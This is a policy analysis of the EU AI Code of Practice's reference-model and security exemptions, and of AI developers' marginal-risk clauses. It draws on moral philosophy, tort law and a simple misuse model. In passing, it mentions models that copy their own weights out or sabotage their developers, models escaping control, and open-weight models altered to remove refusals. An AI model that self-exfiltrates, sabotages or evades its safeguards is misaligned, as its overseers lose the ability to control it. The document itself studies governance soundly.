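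In practice, most comparisons under Appendix 2 will probably be between a provider's new model and one of its own earlier models. The company clauses on marginal risk depend instead on a rival's model, which the company can examine only from outside.

### Showing that the new model is similarly safe

The new model has to meet three further conditions. The first is that the provider, after working through the possible risks, does not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. For example, if the reference model only answers questions and the new one can also operate laboratory equipment, the provider would probably have to describe a new scenario, and the comparison would fail.

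The provider must also run light-weight benchmarks, which are quick tests of ability that need few resources. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. However, the chapter lets the provider disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk, so a higher score doesn't automatically rule a model out.

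Finally, the provider must not know of any difference between the two models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. This includes differences in safeguards, so a model that matches the reference in ability but has a much weaker filter should not qualify. Appendix 2 lets a provider do less checking, on the assumption that the protection is about as good as before. This is very different from company clauses such as OpenAI's section 4.3, which lets the company require less protection because a rival has less.

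The chapter tells providers to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but it doesn't say how wide. It doesn't define "minor" or "material" either. If a novice's success rate rose from 9% to 10%, as in the earlier invented example, a provider could call the increase minor and the AI Office could disagree.

Light-weight benchmarks are also limited evidence. They can show that a new model answers no more questions about virology than the old one, but are less likely to show whether it has become better at guiding a novice through weeks of practical work. The condition on known differences is supposed to catch such changes, but it covers only what the provider knows or could reasonably foresee.

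### What the provider may skip

Similarly safe status lifts five duties, which the chapter sets out in four different places.

| Duty | What it normally involves | When the provider may skip it |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for a given risk as part of the full assessment | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
| Access for external evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Evaluators get free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) | The model is similarly safe for that risk |
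| Six-monthly updates (Measure 7.6) | The provider sends the AI Office a new report on its most capable models | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the model's report (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes the main results and safeguards, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe |
| Public summary of the provider's framework (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes an outline of how it manages risk, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | All of the provider's models are similarly safe |

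All five duties give someone outside the company a view of the model or of how the company manages its risks. For researchers, the most serious loss may be access under Measure 3.5. They can test the ordinary version of a model as paying customers, but only the provider can give them the version with the fewest safeguards. Tests on that version show what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

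Measure 7.6, on updates, requires the model to be similarly safe for each identified risk, while Measure 10.2, on publication, is looser and refers only to "a similarly safe or safer model". Because providers establish similarly safe status risk by risk, a provider could argue that qualifying for manipulation alone lets it avoid publishing anything, including its results on biological weapons. Under the chapter's preamble, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which weighs against this reading.

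CSET criticised the chapter for offering so little transparency. Even without the exemption, a provider has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A provider that relies on the exemption doesn't have to publish one at all. It must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria and why no external evaluator took part, but the public may learn that it used Appendix 2 only if it chooses to disclose this.

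### What stays in force

The provider of a similarly safe model must still identify, analyse and estimate each risk, and its own staff must still run evaluations that are at least state of the art. It must decide whether the risks are acceptable, apply safeguards, and report serious incidents. The provider must also send the AI Office a report on the model before or shortly after the model goes on the market. It must update this report whenever something materially undermines its case for safety, even if it doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates.

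These duties limit how much can stay hidden because of the exemption. In the invented example, the provider's own team might still run the trial and find the 10% success rate. But it might instead choose a cheaper test, because the chapter mentions trials with human participants only as one possible method. Independent evaluators might have insisted on such a trial or run one themselves.

### When a reference model loses its status

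Suppose a provider releases model B without external evaluation because it resembles model A. A year later, researchers discover that model A gives far more help with cyberattacks than anyone had realised. Model A no longer qualifies as a safe reference model for that risk, because the provider now has reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. Under Appendix 2, the provider has six months to find another reference model for B or complete everything it skipped.

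Model B can stay on the market in the meantime, but other parts of the chapter may apply sooner. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" is a reason to update a model's report, and the glossary counts reference models as similar models. An incident with A could therefore require the provider to reassess B within "a reasonable amount of time". If the provider finds B's own risks unacceptable, Commitment 4 requires it to reduce them before going any further, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

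The six months are therefore a grace period for missing checks and don't excuse a danger the provider already knows about. But an external evaluation is one way a provider would find out about such a danger.

### Older models as references

A model from before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, because the appendix lists the date and the assessment as alternatives. The provider must still have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. This is a weak test for a model that nobody examined closely, because the provider may have no grounds to suspect a danger that nobody looked for.

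The date at least stops the number of unassessed reference models from growing. The most advanced models on the EU market at the time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company's new flagship will normally outscore its models from that period, so it will need a more recent reference model that has passed the full assessment. The date is more useful for smaller and cheaper models, which may be no more capable than a flagship from early 2025.

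These older models were not necessarily low-risk. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, for example. If Anthropic used that model as a reference today, the new model's safeguards would have to be about as strong. But Anthropic could do this even if no assessment under the Code had established whether the original safeguards were good enough.

### Chains of comparison

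The appendix doesn't say whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could add up. Suppose a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 4% of the time with a fully assessed model, and each of the next six models raises this rate by half a percentage point. The provider compares each model with the one before it and judges every increase minor. With the sixth successor, the novice succeeds 7% of the time, and independent evaluators may have tested only the original model. If the provider had compared the sixth successor directly with the original, it would have had to explain a three-point increase. Medical device makers in the United States have built long chains of devices, each compared with the one before it.

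A provider could make a reasonable case that the chapter allows this. A reference model must have completed the "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", which consists of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing them if they are not. A similarly safe model goes through all of these steps. The rules for the process include the exemption from external evaluation, so a provider that uses the exemption could say that it has completed the process as written.

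The passage on reference models that lose their status suggests that a similarly safe model can't itself serve as a reference. It requires the provider to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. If parts are still outstanding for a similarly safe model, it can hardly have completed the full process, so it shouldn't qualify as a reference. This reading fits the wording better, would stop a chain of similarly safe models after one step, and follows the preamble's instruction to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. Still, the drafters could easily have ruled out chains explicitly and did not, so a provider might adopt the more convenient reading until the AI Office objects.

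Even on the strict reading, risk can rise over time, because a provider can put a more capable model through the full assessment and then use it as the reference for a new group of similar models. To do so, the provider must find the higher level of risk acceptable in its own right and bring in independent evaluators if it can find qualified ones.

### How the comparison changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 19 December 2024 (European Commission, 2025), had used a looser comparison. It encouraged providers to use what they knew about "similar models" to reduce the depth of their evaluations, and its provisions on reporting and evidence had no separate procedure for reference models. Two models counted as similar if their architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and use matched so closely that most AI safety researchers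 would expect a very similar risk profile. A provider in doubt could ask the AI Office.

A passage on reporting came closer to allowing competitors' models as a baseline. It suggested that a provider might justify a less detailed report by arguing that its model was well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already available in the EU. Those could be any provider's models, and the passage didn't require them to be safe. The draft's more cautious preamble described comprehensive measures as less necessary if a new model was likely to behave like models that companies had already deployed safely, with appropriate safeguards and without significant risks materialising.

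The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an article from a digital policy project. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told providers to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. The term suggests that the drafters meant a model from which a developer derives others. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a company that hosts open-weight models, welcomed the draft for avoiding duplicate work on derived models.

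The final chapter doesn't require the new model to be derived from the reference model, so the comparison can cover models a company trained separately. The drafters also replaced the expected opinion of most safety researchers with the provider's own judgment of what it can reasonably foresee. In return, the provider now has to run benchmarks, leave a safety margin and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

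The second draft allowed a provider to evaluate its own model less thoroughly based on knowledge of a similar model. The final chapter doesn't explicitly allow this, and instead mainly reduces the external testing and reporting required. This better protects the provider's knowledge of its own model, but gives outsiders fewer opportunities to correct the provider's mistakes.

The chairs wrote in the third draft that the Code should resist circumvention, for example by avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A benchmark score is a proxy for danger, and a provider with a commercial reason to reach a particular result has some choice over which benchmarks are relevant. Under the same draft, the AI Office would monitor and review measures that might be open to circumvention.

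### The security exemption in Commitment 6

Commitment 6 of the final chapter covers security, including measures against the theft of model weights. Providers must control who can access the weights, encrypt them, check staff who handle them, and test their defences. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download.

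Almost none of the conditions in Appendix 2 apply to this comparison. The provider doesn't have to examine the open-weight model closely, and no one needs to have found it safe. The exemption would apply even if the open-weight model were extremely dangerous and had no working safeguards. The exemption in Commitment 6 also doesn't mention the safety margin or the justification in the model's report that Appendix 2 requires.

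The exemption makes sense as far as theft is concerned, for much the same reason that Google DeepMind gives for its own provision on security levels. The stolen model would be weaker than the open one, so whether the open one is safe makes little difference to what the thief gains.

However, the wording covers more than this reasoning supports, because it compares the models' overall capabilities rather than each risk separately. A model could be worse than an open-weight rival at mathematics, coding and conversation but better at designing toxins. The provider might call it inferior overall, even though a thief who wanted to make toxins would have good reason to steal it. A stricter reading would require the model to be inferior in every dangerous capability, but the chapter doesn't say so.

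Besides theft by outsiders, Commitment 6 requires measures against sabotage and against models that copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The Code no longer requires a provider that qualifies for the exemption to guard against these threats either, even though the existence of a more capable open-weight model does nothing to prevent sabotage by a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

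The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. A provider that has to protect a model today can stop applying the Code's security measures once a developer releases the weights of a more capable one. Article 55 has no such exception and still requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. If the provider keeps other, more capable models on the same servers, it will still have to protect those.

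### Whether a risk is acceptable because rivals pose it too

Neither of these exemptions lets a provider weaken its filters or refusals because a rival's are weak. If the Code allows this at all, it would have to be under Commitment 4, which has each provider decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Williams and colleagues found that the Code appears to permit comparisons with open models for security risks, but that it is "less clear" whether it permits comparisons with competitors for safety risks. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been a vice-chair of a group that drafted the chapter, so their doubt is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the text.

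Most of the wording supports judging a model's risks on their own, regardless of what other models are available. The provider may proceed only if it finds the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, and the chapter makes no exception for a risk that others already pose. For the four risks that every provider must examine, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, so a rival's release doesn't change the model's tier. The provider must also explain how its tiers keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

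CSET considers it critical that providers define these tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. A provider can still update its framework, but it would have to record the reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

A provider that wanted to use rivals' models as a justification could cite other passages. It chooses its own tiers, which may include "other suitable metrics" besides capabilities. The chapter lists research into the capabilities of other models on the market as one way to gather information, and the provider has to consider that information when deciding what is acceptable. It could therefore write a framework under which a given level of biological capability is acceptable as long as equally capable models are freely available. The AI Office would then have to judge whether that reasoning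 was adequate.

The second draft would have made this harder. Under it, providers were to define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", in line with any AI Office guidance on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final chapter does not require a common scale.

The dispute also depends on what it means for a risk to stem from a model. If an attacker could have used a rival's model to the same effect, a provider might argue that the attack doesn't stem from its own. The chapter's description of weapons risks allows this argument, because it refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors without giving a baseline. A provider could claim that its rivals have already lowered them. But this has the same flaw as a literal reading of Meta's threshold, since the providers of two equally dangerous models could each use the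 other's model as an excuse, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter's purpose.

The AI Act also uses a moving baseline to determine which models its rules on systemic risk cover. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, a capability that once met this definition may no longer do so, even if it is just as dangerous. For now, many models with such capabilities remain covered because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities based on computing power.

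The chairs want the Commission to narrow this group. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computing threshold within a few years. They suggest that the Commission could raise the threshold or announce that it will enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. This would focus a small regulator on the newest dangers. It would also let a model leave the regime altogether because others had overtaken it, which is a much larger concession than anything in Appendix 2.

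The AI Office could settle several of these questions through guidance, which signatories are to follow under the chapter's own terms when they interpret the chapter. The chairs asked for such guidance on an ongoing basis. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to ensure the Code is applied consistently.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, is clearer about the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website containing that information, but not a competitor's chatbot.

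## Is it a good reason that others already offer the same capability?

Developers who want to count rivals' models in the baseline argue that safeguards are expensive and achieve little unless others adopt them, and that a careful company loses its influence if it falls behind. Critics reply that one company's carelessness doesn't excuse another's. Philosophers and courts have long dealt with versions of this dispute, because people often defend a harmful act by saying that somebody else would have done it.

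### Safeguards that others don't share

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say in their frameworks that safeguards achieve less when rivals don't have them. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

The argument is strongest in a case like the invented example from earlier. If the novice can switch freely to the rival's unguarded model, the developer's safeguards lower the danger by one percentage point instead of six. The developer still bears the full burden of the safeguards for a sixth of the benefit. Even Williams and colleagues, who are critical of these clauses, find it intuitively reasonable for a company to scale back in such a case.

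When comparable models reduce a safeguard's benefit, the argument justifies dropping it only if the remaining benefit is less than the cost of running it. The developer has already paid to design and build the safeguard, so removing it would save only the running costs. Whether attackers switch as freely as the example assumes is a separate factual question.

The argument also applies when the danger is severe. When OpenAI added its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself covers only adjusting safeguards, and only under several conditions, but the same reasoning does extend to releasing such a model. If a rival's model has made a catastrophe likely, a second such model may add little to the likelihood, and the case for restraint by the second developer weakens as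 the existing danger grows.

### What the safeguards cost

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of weighing the burden that safeguards place on companies. He helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on its 2026 policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of that policy, he writes that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

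Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical misuse show why safeguards are burdensome. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without its policy, but is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

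He fears that burdensome rules with modest benefits can make safety worse by taking up the time of the employees who care most about it, encouraging staff to satisfy the letter of a rule they think unreasonable, and turning others against safety policies in general.

These costs are real, but they don't obviously justify weaker protection against novices, the threat Anthropic built the filters to address. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had managed to introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect it if something goes wrong.

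The argument is much stronger for the protections that more dangerous models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report which says that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders think its models may well reach the relevant thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for the company to withstand state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar.

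The legitimate work a safeguard blocks is not in itself a reason to consider what competitors offer. If a filter blocks too much legitimate biology and prevents too little harm, a developer can defend relaxing it on those grounds, whatever other models are available. A rival's model affects that decision only by reducing how much harm the filter prevents, so the argument from blocked work depends on the futility argument being right.

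### The careful developer that falls behind

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which describes rules of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. He thought it would be extremely hard to enforce such rules on everyone, and that partial enforcement could leave responsible developers at a disadvantage in a "high-stakes, global technology race". He therefore suggested that early voluntary commitments include "escape clauses", which would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them was close to building more capable models.

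This trigger is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect. A rival with a slightly weaker model and no safeguards would not set it off, because the concern behind it is who leads the field rather than where an attacker can get help.

METR had earlier proposed an escape clause with much stricter conditions, which Karnofsky reproduces. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of dealing with the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. A developer using METR's clause would admit to doing something dangerous and claim that stopping would be worse. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause instead rest on the claim that the company adds little to the danger. A developer has to support the first claim by showing that its presence at the frontier does good, and the second by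 comparing its model with a rival's, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was too dramatic because it assumed everyone would be able to see when the danger had become unacceptable. He describes a "grey zone" instead. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company pausing in those circumstances would seem to be crying wolf, though he accepts that pausing to raise the alarm might one day be the best option.

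Anthropic gives the loss of influence as a main reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that a responsible developer that paused alone could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

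If others already offer the same capability, a company has a reason not to promise a long pause, but little reason to weaken its filters. It doesn't fall behind because its chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen. Anthropic's policy fits this distinction fairly well, since it keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, but makes its commitments to pause depend on what competitors do.

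The evidence that one company's safeguards influence other companies is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. If Anthropic's example contributed to this, a careful company's safeguards do more good than the futility argument allows, because they also change what rivals do. But the timing doesn't prove that its example contributed, and Anthropic has an interest in saying it did. Anthropic also concedes that government action on AI safety has been slow, so staying at the frontier hasn't yet brought the regulation it wanted.

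Another of Karnofsky's reasons for removing the commitment to pause is that it put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, which would do it great harm and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. An alternative remedy would be to have someone outside the company make the assessment, although the company would still have an interest in the result.

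### Whether a careless rival is an excuse

Suppose a laboratory handles a dangerous virus so badly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting an epidemic. A second laboratory that is just as careless wouldn't make the first acceptable. Most people would think both should improve or close, and would find it odd if either cited the other in its defence. Critics of marginal-risk clauses say AI developers are citing each other in the same way, with potentially larger stakes.

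Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity specialists do sometimes consider how much risk an activity adds to what already exists. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk of another may seem fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new dangers. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI developers do not. The analogy also fits some AI risks better than others. Each additional model could escape its developer's control, just as each additional laboratory could have a leak. But a terrorist who wants instructions may need only one model, so a second adds less risk of this kind.

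A further objection is that this reasoning prevents cooperation. Suppose three developers offer identical models without safeguards. A novice succeeds 9% of the time if at least one model is unguarded, and 4% of the time if all three have safeguards. Each developer can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would change nothing, because the novice would use another model. Together, however, the three have raised the success rate by five percentage points. If each considers only its own marginal effect, none has a reason to act, although all three could undo the increase by restoring their safeguards together.

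One answer is for each developer to promise to improve if the others do. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors when all of them have strong protections works roughly this way, although it covers only models that cross the threshold for automated research. Karnofsky doubts that cooperation is realistic. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so the present situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals would hold back if they trusted one another. He declines to name these companies and offers no evidence about them. Even if he is right about them, the objection to a clause that excuses every developer still applies to those that would cooperate, and such a clause makes it harder to tell which ones they are.

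Some of the strongest criticism came in the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said people had made career decisions based on the commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses and that he had seen few specific examples of such promises, though in the post he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave.

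The complaint matters here because a promise can be binding even when keeping it does little good. A company that has only described its current practice may change it when it becomes futile, but if the company made a promise that others relied on, a competitor's behaviour releases it only if the promise said so. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy did contain a clause on competitors, so the dispute is partly about whether people should have believed the text or what employees said.

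Other commenters disputed the idea that a company must accept the political climate. One argued that developers help to create political will, and that Anthropic should announce that a pause is possible and desirable. A reply cited the new policy's industry-wide recommendations and plans for outside review as efforts to build that will. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned that those defending the change stood to gain financially from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. This financial interest doesn't refute the argument from influence, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for it.

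### Glover and Parfit on harm that would happen anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. This makes the bandits uneasy, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers go just as hungry.

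Glover concluded that when a harm comes in degrees, a person who contributes an unnoticeable amount is responsible for that share of it. On this view, a developer can't excuse an increase in risk by pointing out that it is small. The principle is less useful for a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as a single attack that would have succeeded with either of two models.

Derek Parfit discussed that kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter affects whether he dies, so if people were responsible only for the difference they made, neither would have done wrong. Parfit thought this absurd. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. The group that together causes the harm is the smallest one that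 could have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. In the example of the three developers, that group is all three, so none of them has an excuse.

Parfit's account does allow an excuse in other circumstances. In another of his cases, a man has unknowingly drunk a poison that will soon kill him painfully. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. The second person does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thought that this was right and that only the poisoner had harmed the man. Without the poisoning, the second person would have acted differently and the man would have lived.

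A developer that honestly relies on a marginal-risk clause resembles the second person in one respect, because it would have kept its safeguards if its rival had done the same. But that isn't enough to excuse it. The harm must also be unavoidable, which is more plausible if the rival's model is open-weight than if the rival could withdraw it next week. The developer also needs a good reason to act. Giving vaccine researchers a model that no longer blocks their work might be one, but saving money on filters is not comparable to saving a life. Finally, the developer must be responding to what its rival has already done. If two companies each lower their safeguards because they expect the other to, each helps create the harm that the other treats as unavoidable.

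Someone might hold that only the actual difference relaxing safeguards makes matters. That view is the most favorable to marginal-risk clauses, but it requires developers to measure the difference honestly. Parfit warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when the same chance comes up many times. If each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors with many such parts, ignoring those chances will lead to a catastrophe before long. Similarly, a small rise in a novice's chance of success, from 9% to 10%, means ten more successes if a thousand novices try.

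The opposite extreme is a principle that Glover took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which said that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them in through his own actions. A developer that followed this principle would keep its safeguards however little they achieved, and could never use a careless rival as an excuse to relax them. But if a filter stops no attackers and blocks a hundred medical researchers, keeping it harms other people and only helps the developer feel innocent.

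### What a court might say

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions, which is known as the "but for" test. A developer that lowered its safeguards could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model and harmed the victims anyway.

Judges depart from this test when it would let every wrongdoer blame another. In the classic American example, two fires merge and destroy a property that either would have destroyed alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a railway could be liable for such a fire. Under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, if each of several acts would have caused the harm by itself at the same time, each counts as a cause.

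Williams and colleagues apply this idea to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mine owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other mines. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think developers could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance by generating sexual images of them without their consent.

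Workers in real asbestos cases have often been exposed by more than one employer. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), medical science couldn't show which employer's asbestos had given the workers mesothelioma. The House of Lords still allowed them to claim against any employer that had negligently and materially increased the risk. A similar rule would help victims of an attack if investigators knew that the attacker had used several models but couldn't tell which had given the decisive help. English courts have kept this exception narrow, however, so it may not extend to AI.

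Neither rule is needed if the attacker used only one model. The rival's model is then like a second fire that never reached the property. The law generally looks at what actually caused the harm, so someone who shoots dead a man who has just swallowed poison has still killed him. What would have happened otherwise can still reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy who was falling from a bridge grabbed an electric wire and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the electric company had deprived him of very little. A developer might try the same argument, but it would rest on a guess about what a criminal would have done without the developer's model, which is much less certain than the result of a fall.

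Besides causation, a victim would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty and was careless. The developer could argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was the real cause, or that it had been as careful as the rest of its industry. Following industry practice is relevant evidence but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

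A developer that lowers an existing safeguard is in a worse legal position than one that never had it. As Williams and colleagues point out, a company that has recognised a risk and protected against it can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. The disclosures that make a marginal-risk clause more acceptable would also strengthen a victim's case. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and Anthropic has to report when it considers the absolute risk high. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to avoid the clause and weaken its safeguards in a way it doesn't have to announce.

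## Does total risk stay the same when a second developer lowers its safeguards?

A developer that uses a marginal-risk clause makes the factual claim that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to the total danger because a careless rival already offers a comparable model. How true this is depends on whether the danger comes from deliberate misuse, accidents, or models that escape human control.

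### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, one with safeguards (the guarded model) and one without (the lax model). Let A be the number of people who try to use AI in an attack. A share m of them go to the guarded model first, and the rest start with the lax one. When the guarded model refuses to help, a share s of those who started with it switch to the lax model, while the others keep trying or give up. An attacker succeeds with probability q without safeguards and q0 with them.

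While the guarded model keeps its safeguards, successes come from people who start with the lax model, people who switch to it, and people who stay with the guarded model.

successes before = A × (1 − m) × q + A × m × s × q + A × m × (1 − s) × q0

If the second developer removes its safeguards, every attacker succeeds with probability q, whichever model they use, so the total becomes A × q. The difference is the harm that relaxing adds:

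added harm = A × m × (1 − s) × (q − q0)

In an example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 attackers start with the guarded model (m = 0.6) and 40 start with the lax one. Attackers who use the lax model succeed 10% of the time (q = 10%), so the 40 have 4 successes on average. Of the 60, 48 switch to the lax model after a refusal (s = 0.8), and 4.8 of them succeed on average. The other 12 stay with the guarded model, where the success rate is 1% (q0 = 1%), and average 0.12 successes. That makes 8.92 successful attacks with the safeguards in place and 10 without them, an increase of 1.08, or about 12%.

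If the lax model didn't exist and all 100 attackers had to use the guarded one, its safeguards would prevent nine attacks. With the lax model available, they prevent 1.08, so they lose 88% of their benefit. The share that remains is always m × (1 − s), which here is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. If each successful attack killed a thousand people, relaxing the safeguards would cause about 1,080 more deaths. That is a meaningful increase, even though a developer could fairly say that an expensive filter prevents few attacks for its price.

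As long as some attackers start with the guarded model, the added harm is zero only if all of them would switch or if the safeguards did nothing in the first place. Other changes to the example move the result in both directions:

| Assumption changed | Successes before | Successes after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Only half would switch | 7.30 | 10 | 2.70 |
| 95% would switch | 9.73 | 10 | 0.27 |
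| The developer relaxes only partly, so that q0 rises to 5% | 8.92 | 9.40 | 0.48 |
| The guarded model is more capable, with 12% success once unguarded | 8.92 | 11.20 | 2.28 |

The partial case is closest to OpenAI's clause, which requires the company to stay more protective than its rival. In the last row, a capability lead of two percentage points more than doubles the added harm, because attackers who would have switched to the rival's model now get better help than that model could give them. A developer that misjudges which model is stronger could therefore get the whole comparison wrong.

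### Whether attackers switch

Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which misuse risk would stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor. Attackers must know about the competitor's lax model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and say the list may be incomplete. The first two conditions determine s in the formula.

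Attackers are more likely to know about unguarded models than they were two years ago. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 open-weight models that people have altered with one popular technique to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the maker of a tool for altering models told the Financial Times that people had downloaded the versions made with it 13 million times. That figure is his own claim and counts downloads, not people, many of whom may have wanted nothing more harmful than uncensored fiction. Still, a would-be attacker no longer needs much expertise to find such a model.

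An attacker may find an unguarded model that is less capable than the guarded one. The Irish Times notes that open models have historically caught up with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. During that gap, an attacker who gives up on the newest closed model has to accept a weaker one. Williams and colleagues add that moving from a closed model to an open one may be comparatively expensive and laborious, because the user has to supply the computing power and set the model up.

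Even two models with identical weights may not be equally useful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the owner of a closed model can run it on faster hardware and connect it to tools, private data and a long memory. An attacker who downloads an equivalent model gets none of this automatically. A developer that compares only test scores could therefore overestimate how well a model with weaker safeguards replaces its own.

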